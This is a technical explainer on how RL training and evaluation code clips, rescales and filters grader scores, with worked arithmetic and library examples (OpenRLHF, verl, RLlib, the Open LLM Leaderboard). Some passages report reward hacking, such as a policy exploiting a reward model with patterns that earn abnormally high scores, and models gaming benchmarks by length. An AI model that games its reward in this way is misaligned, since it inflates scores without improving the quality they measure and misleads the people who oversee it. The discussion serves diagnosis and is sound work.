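# Checking RL training and evaluation configurations for undocumented score transformations

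## How a raw score becomes the number that is plotted

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Evaluation, the testing of finished models, also uses scores. In both, a grader returns a number for each output, called the raw score. Other code then processes that score before it reaches the chart a researcher looks at, and may cap it, rescale it, drop it or replace it with a default. The recorded score is the number used in training, logged or published after all these changes. Checking a configuration for score transformations means working out what the code does to the raw score to produce the recorded score.

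Suppose a researcher plots the recorded scores of several thousand answers. Most form a smooth hump around 8, but 16% are exactly 10 and none are higher. Two explanations fit this chart equally well. The model may have learned what earns a 10 and stopped there, or the grader may have returned higher scores, such as 10.4, 11.9 and 13.2, which a line of code replaced with 10.

The spike of tens could support a charge of gaming only if it came from the model's answers and not from the software that recorded the scores. Even then, the spike wouldn't be enough, since the answers might deserve their tens. Gaming means that a model, or the people tuning it, raises the recorded score without improving the quality that the score should measure. The definition includes people because they do this too. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes chat models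 whose makers tuned them to narrow test sets and claimed they beat much larger models, but which held up poorly against those models in real use.

### Graders and the group advantage

The policy is the model being trained. It writes a response to each prompt, and often several. Three kinds of grader are common.

A verifier is an ordinary program that checks an answer. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the policy ends its response with 77 in a box. The verifier extracts the 77 with a simple pattern search, compares it with the stored answer, and returns a score of 1. A wrong answer gets 0. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the policy's code on inputs with known outputs. It usually returns 1 only if every test passes, though some setups give partial credit based on the share of tests that pass.

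A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. It is typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number per response. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a 2-point lead gives a probability of about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out. A reward model's scale therefore has no natural zero, and the formula doesn't set a maximum either.

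An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to grade. It answers in prose, so other code has to extract the verdict from its reply.

The shape of the histogram depends partly on the type of grader. A judge told to score in whole numbers from 1 to 10 will give many exact tens. A reward model outputs decimals such as 9.87, so if 16% of its scores were exactly 10, the likely cause would be code that runs after it. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 can't produce a 10 unless something multiplies its output.

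Training seldom uses a score as it stands. In a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt and the software compares each with its siblings. Let r be the score of one response, m the mean score of its group and s the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around that mean. The group advantage is then

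A = (r − m) / s

A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of eight responses to a maths problem are right (score 1) and six are wrong (score 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the group provides no training signal.

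Adding 5 to every score in the group, or doubling every score, doesn't change A, because the change cancels in the fraction. Two runs with different-looking score charts may therefore train the policy identically. Clipping, which replaces every score beyond a bound with the bound itself, doesn't cancel. With a cap at 10, raw scores of 11 and 14 both become 10, so the policy no longer learns that one response was better.

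### The score path

The score path is the sequence of steps that turns a raw score into a recorded score. An inspection should also cover two earlier steps, generating the response and parsing it, because they determine what the grader receives.

| Step | In training | In evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Policy writes one or more responses per prompt, up to a token limit | Model under test answers each question, also up to a limit |
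| Parsing | Code looks for the final answer in the text | Same |
| Grading | Grader returns the raw score | Same |
| Error handling | Code substitutes a preset score, retries or stops | Same |
| Length rules | Penalties for long or cut-off responses | Length correction on some chat benchmarks |
| Rescaling | Normalization of scores; group advantage | Conversion to a common scale, such as percentages; no advantage |
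| Clipping | A setting in the training library, sometimes on by default | Possible inside the scoring code |
| Filtering | Code drops samples or whole groups outside a score range | Code may drop items that failed |
| Aggregation | Mean over a batch | Mean over a benchmark |
| Log or plot | Training curve, dashboard | Results table, leaderboard |

Real software does not always follow this order. For instance, a length rule can come before grading. When a response hits the token limit and stops mid-sentence, it is unlike the text the reward model was trained on, and Lambert warns that the model's scores become unpredictable. His solution is to use the reward model only on responses that finished and to give the others a penalty, which means the unfinished responses have a recorded score but no raw score.

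A single function can handle grading, parsing and errors. In *Reward Loop*, a manual page for the open-source training library verl, Ding gives a sample function that sends the question and the policy's solution to an LLM judge. The function splits the reply at blank lines and converts the last block to a whole number. If the conversion fails, the score is 0. The policy therefore gets the same score as it would for a worthless solution if the judge ends with "Score: 8" instead of a bare 8, or reaches its 4,096-token limit before giving a verdict. Another sample on the same page has no such fallback, so an unreadable reply raises an error instead of producing a score. Both are only samples, but users do adapt them, and the resulting histograms would look very different because only the first function records unreadable replies as zeros.

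Settings control most of the middle steps. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, the manual of another open-source library, lists a penalty for overlong responses, a normalization that uses the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, a clip and a range filter. Their order changes the result. If the software normalizes first, most scores fall within a few units of zero and a bound at 10 rarely has any effect. If it clips first, the same bound applies to the reward model's original scale and may clip a sixth of the scores. Lambert finds that popular open-source tools vary widely in such details, so the order in one library is a poor guide to the order in another.

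A run may record more than one final score. A custom reward function in OpenRLHF returns "rewards", from which the trainer computes advantages; "scores", which the range filter uses; and "extra_logs", which go to the dashboard. In the manual's example, all three hold the same values or their average, but users can make them different. Even if they start out equal, the trainer clips the rewards after the function returns, so an average that the function sent to the dashboard doesn't reflect the clipping. Anyone reading a chart from such a run needs to know which of these numbers it shows. An average can also look normal when a sixth of the scores behind it are identical.

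### Three grades of "undocumented"

A transformation is undocumented if it appears in neither the run's records nor the published method, even if the library's manual describes it. Undocumented transformations range from defaults that anyone could look up in five minutes to steps that no outsider could find.

The mildest kind of undocumented step is one that the manual states but the run's records omit. OpenRLHF clips rewards to the range from −10 to 10 by default, and the manual lists this in a table of settings. The manual also gives a minimal command for launching a run, with "the essential flags only", which includes the range filter and its limits but omits the clip. A team that archives this command as its record of the run therefore has no record of the clipping bounds. The omission is harmless for a verifier that returns 0 or 1, because no score comes near 10. If the team switches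 to a reward model with a wider scale, the same unstated default can produce the spike in the histogram. Published methods have gaps of this kind too. Lambert, listing the techniques that well-known reasoning models used, cautions that some papers may have used a technique "and not mentioned it".

A worse case is a step that exists in the code but not in the manual or the formula that describes it. For the group advantage, Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from the course that accompanies his book, gives the formula above, followed by code that adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation before dividing. This prevents division of zero by zero when every response in a group gets the same score, and the lecture lists the invalid advantages that would result among the silent bugs of this kind of training. A less visible difference is that the formula averages the squared deviations over all G responses in the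 group, while the PyTorch function used in the code divides by G − 1 by default. In the example of eight responses, the right answers get 1.62 from the code and 1.73 from the formula. The lecture prints both the formula and the code, so these steps are documented there. But if a paper printed only the formula and ran the code, both steps would be undocumented, and a reader who recomputed the advantages by hand would get numbers about 7% too large with no explanation.

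The hardest transformation to detect is one inside a custom function or a remote scoring service, because the configuration file holds only a pointer to it. In OpenRLHF, one setting names a trained reward model, and another holds either the path of a Python file or the web address of a server. The manual's example starts a reward-model server with normalization switched on, then starts the trainer with only the server's address. The trainer's configuration can therefore be complete and still omit the normalization, because another program applies it. This also makes the label "raw" unreliable, since the manual describes its clip as acting on "raw rewards", but the rewards from this server have already been rescaled. In verl, the pointer is the path to a custom reward function. Ding requires one whenever the grader is a generative reward model (verl's term for a language model that grades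 by writing text, in effect an LLM judge), so the rule that turns a failed parse into a 0 will normally be in a file that the configuration only names. Somebody can also edit that file between two runs without changing its path, and the two configurations will still match exactly.

### What counts as a fault

None of these steps is suspicious in itself. Lambert explains that rescaling scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one keeps training stable. A penalty for cut-off responses keeps the reward model from being used on text it cannot score reliably. Some transformations exist to prevent gaming. The chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench adopted a length correction after many models had learned to score well by writing at length, and this gave models with shorter, more useful responses a chance to win. Removing the correction to report raw scores would make the ranking worse. These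 steps become a problem when they are not recorded, because a later reader cannot tell the effect of a deliberate and sensible step from something the model did.

Clipping may affect the trained model less than it affects how a person reads the model's chart. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the effect on the model for a method that learns its reward from expert solutions. The experiment trained a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with five pairs of clipping bounds and once with no clip, keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. The share of held-out problems solved at the first attempt ranged from 52% to 58%. Bounds of −5 and 5 gave 58%, bounds of −10 and 10 gave 52%, and no clip gave 58%, so the width of the bounds made no consistent difference. The paper concludes that clipping is a secondary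 design choice under this recipe. That seems fair for one model on one benchmark, though somebody repeating the work would still want to explain the six-point gap. The paper prints the bounds beside each result, which would help them begin.

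## Clip parameters, score caps and rescaling

A clip with lower bound a and upper bound b turns a raw score x into

min(max(x, a), b)

In min(max(x, a), b), the inner max raises any score below a to a, and the outer min lowers any score above b to b. Scores between the bounds don't change. Some code uses only min(x, b), which is a cap, or only max(x, a), which is a floor.

### The mark a clip leaves on a distribution

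A cap replaces every raw score above b with b. The histogram of recorded scores therefore has a spike at b and nothing to its right, and the height of the spike is the share of raw scores that reached b. Statisticians call this spike a point mass. They call the effect of the clip censoring, because the sample stays in the data but its value beyond the bound is lost. A range filter instead removes out-of-range samples altogether.

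The earlier histogram, with 16% of answers at exactly 10, is what a cap would produce from quite ordinary raw scores. Suppose the raw scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is one standard deviation above the mean, and 15.9% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so a cap at 10 puts 15.9% of the samples at exactly 10. It also lowers the mean. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (b − μ) / σ. The mean after the cap is

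μ − σ [φ(z) − z (1 − Φ(z))]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z and φ(z) is the height of its curve at z. Here z is 1, the bracket comes to 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083, and the mean drops from 8 to 7.83. The standard deviation drops from 2 to 1.73. The median stays at 8, because fewer than half of the samples reach the cap.

The distortion grows as the model improves. In the table below, the raw mean rises while the raw standard deviation stays at 2 and the cap stays at 10.

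| Raw mean | Share at exactly 10 | Recorded mean | Recorded standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3% | 5.98 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 15.9% | 7.83 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 9.20 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 84.1% | 9.83 | 0.52 |

The raw mean rises by 2 points from each row to the next, but the recorded mean rises by 1.85, then 1.37, then 0.63. On a training chart, the model appears to level off just below 10, with more and more of its answers earning exactly the maximum, even though its raw scores are still climbing at the same rate.

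The policy loses information too. In the last row, if the software compares responses in groups of eight and the scores are independent, all eight scores exceed the cap in about a quarter of the groups. They are all recorded as 10, so those groups provide no training signal.

Developers accept these drawbacks because a single extreme score can obscure the differences between the other scores in its group. Suppose the reward model gives 6, 7 and 8 to three sensible responses and −45 to a fourth that ends in gibberish. The mean is −6 and the standard deviation is 22.5, so the sensible responses get advantages of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.62. The policy learns to avoid gibberish but learns almost nothing about which sensible response was best. With a floor at −10, the three advantages become 0.44, 0.57 and 0.71, and the gap between the highest and lowest is three times as wide. The case for a bound is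 weaker when the reward model is dependable, because an extreme score is then more likely to be accurate.

A clip can also hide real gaming. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters against a reward model. During training, the reward distribution changed shape and developed a long tail, yet neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses to be better. They concluded that the policy was exploiting the reward model with particular patterns that earned abnormally high scores. A tight cap would have given every score in that tail the same value. Anyone who had only the recorded scores could count the samples at the cap but couldn't tell how far their raw scores exceeded it.

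### Squashing functions

A squashing function also keeps scores within limits, but it compresses the scale gradually. The two common ones are the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which stays between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), which stays between −1 and 1. One use is to put an unbounded reward-model score on a scale similar to a verifier's score of 0 or 1 before adding the two.

Squashing functions such as tanh and sigmoid preserve the order of raw scores and keep different scores different, so they create no point mass. Scores do crowd together near the limits. For example, 10 × tanh(x / 10), which has limits at −10 and 10, maps raw scores of 0 and 3 to 0 and 2.9, and raw scores of 11 and 14 to 8.0 and 8.9. The policy can still learn that the 14 was better than the 11, although the gap has shrunk from 3 points to less than 1. A reader who knows the function can also recover the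 raw score, which is ln(s / (1 − s)) for a sigmoid output s. The reader can't recover a score beyond a clip's bound, because all such scores have the same output.

Rounding can give squashed scores a spike at 1 that looks like the result of a clip, even when the configuration contains no clip. If raw scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, a sigmoid maps 58% of them above 0.9995, and a dashboard that shows three decimals will print all of these as 1.000. Low-precision arithmetic can create the same ties in the stored data. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, has no value between 0.9961 and 1, so storing the squashed scores in this format would turn about 81% of them into exactly 1.

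Low precision also causes a few ties in raw scores. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 values are one sixteenth apart, so in the worked example rounding alone would put about 0.8% of uncapped scores at exactly 10. A few scores of exactly 10 therefore don't indicate a cap, but 16% is far too many for rounding to explain.

### Settings with similar names

A search for "clip" in a training configuration usually finds several settings, most of them unrelated to the score. OpenRLHF, for example, has one setting that bounds the reward and several that bound other quantities.

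| Setting | What it bounds | Changes the score? |
|---|---|---|
| `--reward.clip_range` | Reward for a response | Yes |
| `--actor.eps_clip` | Ratio of a token's new probability to its old one | No |
| `--actor.dual_clip` | Size of the update when the advantage is negative | No |
| `--critic.value_clip` | Change in the critic's prediction | No |
| `--actor.max_norm` | Length of the gradient | No |
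| `--algo.advantage.is_correction_threshold` | Mismatch between token probabilities in generation and in training | No |

The ratio clip belongs to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. In the formula that Zheng and colleagues give, the software divides the probability that the updated policy assigns to a token by the probability that the old policy assigned to it. For each token, PPO then tries to increase the smaller of two products:

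ratio × A and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

Here A is the advantage and ε is the clip setting, which is 0.2 by default in OpenRLHF. Suppose the advantage is 1.73 and the token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, which the clip reduces to 1.2, so the smaller product is 2.1 instead of 2.6. Raising the probability further in this update would not increase the objective. Clipping does not change the score that produced the advantage.

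The value clip limits how much the critic's prediction can change in one update, and its default is 0.5. The critic is a second network that some versions of PPO train to predict scores. The gradient-norm clip applies later still, to the gradient, which lists the direction and size of the change training would make to each of the model's weights. If the gradient's overall length exceeds the limit, the software shrinks the whole list in proportion, so a limit of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 4 to a quarter of its size.

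These settings affect what the policy learns, and therefore the scores of its later responses, but they can't put a spike in the histogram of scores the grader has already given. The similar names can also mislead readers of a published method. A paper that reports "clipping with ε = 0.2" has specified the ratio clip but not whether the run clipped its rewards.

### Defaults, and a reward of 9 that became 1

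Libraries differ in what they do when the user doesn't set a bound. If a run specifies no reward settings, OpenRLHF clips rewards to between −10 and 10 but doesn't normalize them, because normalization is off by default.

In TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library built on PyTorch, users have to add the reward-clipping component and choose its bounds themselves. PyTorch's manual page for the component, *RewardClipping*, lists `None` as the default for both bounds. The bounds are named `clamp_min` and `clamp_max` in the function's signature on that page, but `clip_min` and `clip_max` in the parameter list just below it. Someone who searches a project's code for the names in the parameter list will miss every use that follows the signature.

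The `clip_rewards` setting in RLlib, Ray's reinforcement-learning library, can apply a different formula from the one at the start of this section. In the forum thread *PPO.train incorrect result*, a user had built a mock environment that gave a reward of 9.0 at every step and ended each episode after three steps. The software reported the number of steps as both the highest and the lowest episode reward. The user asked whether this was a bug and how to install an older version of Ray.

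The reply pointed to a line in the user's configuration, `clip_rewards = True`. With this value, RLlib replaces each reward with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. The arithmetic fits, since three rewards of 9 add up to 27 and three of 1 add up to 3. The discount factor in the same configuration, 0.99, would have lowered the 27 only to 26.7. The reply links to the RLlib code that defines the rule, but nobody in the thread reports a rerun with the setting off, which would have confirmed the cause directly.

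A reward of 0.5 distinguishes sign clipping, which raises it to 1, from an ordinary clip between −1 and 1, which leaves it unchanged. Both turn a constant reward of 9 into 1, so testing with that value can't distinguish them. Sign clipping also loses far more information about the distribution, because it leaves at most three values. It would turn nearly every score in the worked example into 1.

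The user had set this transformation themselves, in the posted code a few lines above the call that started training, but it still looked like a fault in the library.

### Rescaling and the order of steps

Rescaling shifts and stretches scores without bounding them. It replaces each score x with (x − c) / k, where c and k are either fixed constants or statistics such as a mean and a standard deviation. With fixed constants, the histogram keeps its shape and only the numbers on the axis change.

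When the statistics used for rescaling change during training, the same response with the same raw score can get a high recorded score early in training and a low one later. If c is the mean of the current batch, the average recorded score is zero at every step, so the chart stays flat however much the model improves. If c is a running mean over past batches, the recorded average mainly shows how fast the scores have risen recently.

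Rescaling cancels out of the group advantage, but only if it applies to everything that goes into the reward. Many setups subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Zheng and colleagues write the total as

r − η × KL

where r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Halving r and leaving η alone has the same effect on the balance between the two terms as doubling η. The policy then stays closer to the original model, although nobody changed the setting that is supposed to control this.

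The effect of a bound depends on whether the software clips or rescales first. In the worked example, if the software clips first, a bound of 10 means 10 raw units and affects 15.9% of samples. If it standardizes first, the same bound is 10 standard deviations above the mean, a raw score of 28, which normally distributed scores would essentially never reach.

The order of capping and standardizing also determines where the spike appears. If the software caps at 10 and then standardizes the capped scores, the tens move to (10 − 7.83) / 1.73, or 1.25. Few readers would suspect a cap from a spike at 1.25, since it isn't a round number. With batch statistics, the spike would also shift as the raw mean rises, from 1.25 at a mean of 8 to 0.68 at 10 and 0.32 at 12. A histogram that pools the whole run would then show a broad bump instead of a spike.

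Zheng and colleagues standardize the scores and then clip them to the range from −δ to δ. One value they tried for δ was 0.3 standard deviations, which is very tight. If the scores are normally distributed, 76% of them lie outside the bounds, so 38% are set to −0.3 and another 38% to 0.3. In the worked example, the bounds on the raw scale would be 7.4 and 8.6. A chart of the clipped rewards would show two tall spikes with a thin strip between them, caused by the clip alone.

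The OpenRLHF manual does not specify which step runs first. It describes both as acting on "raw rewards", which can't be true when both are on, because the second step acts on scores the first has already changed. Users have to find the order in the code or by testing.

Averaging clipped rewards before logging them can remove the spike at the clip bound. The method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives each token of a response a reward, clips the token rewards, averages them over the response and then standardizes the averages within the group. A response's average reaches the bound only if all its token rewards do. A histogram of response scores can therefore look smooth even when hundreds of token rewards were clipped.

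### The floor in the Open LLM Leaderboard

Evaluation code rescales scores so that different benchmarks fit on one scale. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, combined six benchmarks in this way. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the manual page of the company that ran it, gives the process as two steps: subtract the score that random guessing would earn, then scale the result to run from 0 to 100. As a formula, with g for the guessing score, this is

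100 × (raw − g) / (1 − g)

GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, offers four answers per question, so the expected accuracy from random guessing, g, is 0.25. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly gets a rescaled score of 100 × (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 46.67.

The example code on the page has a third step that the two-step description omits. If the raw score is below g, the code returns 0. A model with 20% correct on GPQA would get −6.67 from the description and 0 from the code. Because of this floor, every model that did worse than chance gets exactly 0, and the published score doesn't show how far below chance it was.

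The floor also gives random guessing a positive average score. On a benchmark of 200 four-option questions, guessers average 25%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, or 4.1 points on the normalized scale. Roughly half of them score below 25% and get 0, while the rest keep their positive scores, so the average is about 1.6. A difference of a point or two at the bottom of such a ranking therefore means very little.

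For benchmarks with subtasks, the code applies the floor to each subtask score before averaging. MUSR, a reasoning benchmark, has three subtasks with two, five and three answer options. Suppose a model scores 0.45, 0.25 and 0.40 on them. The formula alone gives −10, 6.25 and 10, which average 2.1. With the floor, the −10 becomes 0 and the average more than doubles to 5.4. Because the final score isn't 0, readers can't tell from it that a floor was applied.

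In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a researcher recomputed the leaderboard's published results for Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. The code followed the manual page and included the floor, but its scores matched the leaderboard's on only two of the six benchmarks. The researcher asked whether there were undocumented rules.

Such a rule probably existed for one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The leaderboard listed the model's score as 25.19, but the results file contained two accuracies, 18.48% for whole prompts and 31.89% for individual instructions. Another user guessed that the leaderboard averaged them, and the average is 25.19. Hugging Face's manual page lists both accuracies but no averaging step.

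Another mismatch came from an error in the researcher's own code. For MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the code returned 18.61 and the leaderboard showed 9.57. The code had set the guessing score to 0, but the benchmark's questions have up to ten options. With a guessing score of 0.1, the formula gives 100 × (0.1861 − 0.1) / 0.9, which is 9.57. The other two gaps, on GPQA and a set of maths problems, were under half a point. For both, the researcher's code averaged several subtasks with equal weight, and Hugging Face treats GPQA as a single task, so a difference in weighting is a plausible cause. All of these mismatches looked the same in the table of results, although one was likely due to an unwritten rule, one was an ordinary error and two were small differences that nobody explained.

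### Effects on the trained model

Evidence is mixed on whether these steps change the model itself as well as its chart. In the clipping experiment described earlier, the share of maths problems solved varied by six percentage points between settings, but on closer inspection the clipping bounds do not seem to have caused this gap.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* computes each token's reward as ln(D / (1 − D)), where D is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the token belongs to sound reasoning. The reward reaches 1 when D is about 0.73 and passes 10 only when D is above 0.99995. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 should therefore change many of them, while clipping to between −10 and 10 should change very few unless the classifier is extremely overconfident. The results were 57% with the tight bounds, 52% with the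 wide bounds and 58% with no clipping. The wide bounds should have given the result closest to no clipping but gave the one furthest from it, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of clipping.

The experiment also sampled several answers per problem and used the learned reward to pick the best one, and this measure supports the same conclusion. Adding the reported gain to the first-attempt result gives between 68% and 70% for all six settings. The paper's 95% intervals, about two points either side, separate the best first-attempt result from the worst. However, if they cover only the sampling of test answers, as the bootstrapped intervals in the main results do, they don't account for random variation between training runs. The recipe also had two other safeguards against unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about clipping in a recipe without them.

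Zheng and colleagues found somewhat more benefit from scaling or clipping the rewards and advantages, which made training more stable than plain PPO. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation without clipping them made little difference to the course of training. Even the run with δ at 0.3 showed the same steady upward drift in its warning measures, so they inferred that it would probably collapse later. They ran these comparisons on a subset of their Chinese data and stopped before the models reached their best results, so the comparisons are better evidence about early stability than about final quality.

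A change in rescaling had a much larger effect in another study. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to write programs for a selection puzzle. The program must choose the items from a list with the highest possible total value. Certain pairs of items add or subtract value, and strict rules limit which items can go together. The quality score ranges from 0 to 1 and is the value of the chosen items divided by an estimate of the best possible value. A solution that breaks a rule scores 0.

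The experiment changed only one term in that estimate. The original version multiplied the average bonus for a good pair by the largest number of pairs that could count, while the alternative added up the largest bonuses. Massoudi and colleagues trained three models with each version, using three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). With the original estimate, the models' programs obeyed all the rules on an average of 97.8% of test puzzles, and the three runs had nearly identical scores. With the alternative, the average fell to 70.4%, and the separate runs scored 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%.

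A different divisor might change the advantage for two reasons, even though all responses in a group address the same puzzle and share the same estimate. First, stretching every score in a group leaves the advantage unchanged, but the new divisor shrinks only the quality part of the reward, which is a weighted sum of quality (0.7), successful execution (0.2) and correct format (0.1). Second, changing the divisor changes which solutions the limit at 1 affects.

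A small puzzle shows both effects. Suppose the items' own values can contribute at most 5, only one pair can count, and the possible bonuses are 9, 5 and 1. The original estimate is 5 plus the average bonus of 5, or 10. The alternative is 5 plus the largest bonus of 9, or 14. A valid solution worth 6 earns 0.42 from the quality part under the original estimate and 0.30 under the alternative. A solution that breaks a rule earns 0 from it under both, so the alternative weakens the incentive to obey the rules. Solutions worth 10 and 12 both reach the quality score limit of 1 under the original estimate, but score 0.71 and 0.86 under the alternative. The failures fit the first effect better, since broken rules accounted for 829 of the 3,000 test results with the alternative estimate and timeouts for only 59.

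Each version was run only three times. If the estimate made no difference and two of the six runs were going to fail anyway, both failures would be among the three alternative runs one time in five. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the recipe is fragile than that this estimate causes a 27-point drop. Massoudi and colleagues similarly conclude that the normalization is a consequential part of the design and that the recipe is strongly sensitive to the seed. They also print both formulas, which readers need because "we normalized the quality score to between 0 and 1" would describe either version.

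## Range filters and samples that disappear

A range filter removes samples, or whole groups of samples, whose score falls outside a stated range. Statisticians call this truncation, as opposed to the censoring that a clip causes.

### What a filter does to a distribution

Take the raw scores from the earlier example, which follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, and drop everything above 10 instead of capping it. The histogram peaks at 8, slopes down to 61% of its peak height and stops abruptly at 10. It has no spike at the edge, because the 15.9% of samples that scored higher are no longer in the data. With the same symbols as before, the mean of the remaining samples is

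μ − σ φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here the filter lowers the mean to 8 − 2 × 0.242 / 0.841, or 7.42. It also lowers the median from 8 to 7.60, whereas capping scores at 10 would leave the median at 8.

| Raw mean | Share above 10 | Mean with a cap at 10 | Mean after dropping scores above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3% | 5.98 | 5.89 |
| 8 | 15.9% | 7.83 | 7.42 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 9.20 | 8.40 |
| 12 | 84.1% | 9.83 | 8.95 |

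The raw mean rises by 6 points from the top row to the bottom, the capped mean by 3.85 and the filtered mean by 3.06. By the last row, the filtered mean includes only the lowest-scoring sixth of the model's answers.

A range filter removes samples whose scores fall outside the range, so someone who has only the surviving scores can't tell whether it dropped ten samples or ten thousand. A cap keeps such samples and sets their scores to the limit, so the reader can still count how many reached it. Logging the number of samples before and after a filter shows how many it removed.

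OpenDCAI's *RMFilter* (2025) documents a tool that selects fine-tuning data by reward-model score and keeps samples between 0.2 and 0.8 unless the user changes the bounds. The page recommends it for removing low-quality responses, but the upper bound also removes the highest-scoring ones, so a histogram of the resulting dataset would stop abruptly at 0.8.

A filter can also remove samples from the middle of the score range. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* reports that a reward model's highest and lowest scores are its most reliable, and uses the score to choose which samples to train on. If a filter keeps only the two ends, the histogram has two humps with a gap between them, and a reader could easily mistake them for two different kinds of response.

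### Dynamic sampling

Many runs that train models on maths problems use dynamic sampling to filter out whole groups of responses. The method comes from *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. Groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect provide no training signal. As training goes on, more questions get only correct responses, so each batch contains fewer useful groups and the updates become noisier. Dynamic sampling drops the groups that provide no signal and generates responses to other questions until the batch is full.

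Suppose the policy writes 8 answers to each question and gets 90% of them right. The chance that all 8 are right is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so 43% of the groups vanish. They contained only right answers, so the accuracy over the surviving samples drops to (0.90 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 82%. For any success rate p and group size n, the accuracy over the survivors is

(p − pⁿ) / (1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| True success rate | Groups dropped | Accuracy over surviving samples |
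|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 43% | 82.4% |
| 99% | 92% | 87.1% |

With groups of 8, accuracy over the surviving samples cannot exceed 87.5%, because every surviving group contains at least one wrong answer. If the curve levels off just below this value, the model may appear to have stopped learning, even if it now gets nearly everything right.

When questions differ in difficulty, the curve can fall even while the model improves. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a success rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 20%. The true accuracy and the accuracy over the surviving groups are both 50%. After more training, the success rates are 99% and 30%. The true accuracy has risen to 64.5%, but the filter now removes nearly all the easy groups, so the accuracy over the surviving groups has dropped to 36%.

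The chart is accurate if the software averages the scores before filtering them, which the metric's name may indicate. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, tells users to monitor `filtered_reward`, which covers only the surviving prompts. Comparing this curve with an unfiltered one from another library would show a gap caused by the filtering rather than by the models.

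NVIDIA's library also logs how many rounds of generation each batch needed and how many usable samples it discarded as surplus. In the guide's example configuration, the software samples 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512. If 1,000 of those prompts produce mixed results, the software discards 488 usable groups.

Libraries also differ in which number they test. NVIDIA's version keeps groups whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. verl's version of DAPO, according to its *Recipe* page (2025), lets users choose the metric and drops groups in which every answer has the same value. The choice matters when a run adds a length penalty, as DAPO does. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, but one is too long and loses half a point. The software keeps the group if the metric includes the penalty, but drops it if the metric is accuracy, so the policy doesn't learn to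 avoid the long answer.

Filtering can also make a chart understate how often a cap applied. In the last row of the first table, a cap at 10 would give all eight responses a score of exactly 10 in a quarter of the groups. If the software then removes groups whose scores are all identical, the share of samples at 10 falls from 84% to 79%.

Some methods filter out prompts before the policy writes any responses to score. *Act Only When It Pays* (2025) uses past rewards to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. This made training up to twice as fast in its experiments without reducing accuracy. The skipped prompts have no raw scores, so a log can record only that the software skipped them.

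### Effects of dynamic sampling on the model

Estimates of the benefit of dynamic sampling vary. In *DAPO*, adding it as the last of several techniques raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a competition maths test, from 42% to 50%. In verl's reproduction runs, the model scored 52% with dynamic sampling and 50% without it. verl lists one training record for each setting, so its 2-point gap could easily be chance, and the 8-point gap in *DAPO* may be partly chance.

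*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held the model back once accuracy had peaked, at around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only the inferior ones. That doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops each group whole and keeps only groups with at least one correct response. The result may still be right, but it needs a different explanation.

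A better-founded objection is that the filter often drops hard questions. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in 66% of attempts, and the filter will drop the group. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and proposes generating more responses to hard prompts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of correct responses to hard prompts, which adds another step to look for in an inspection.

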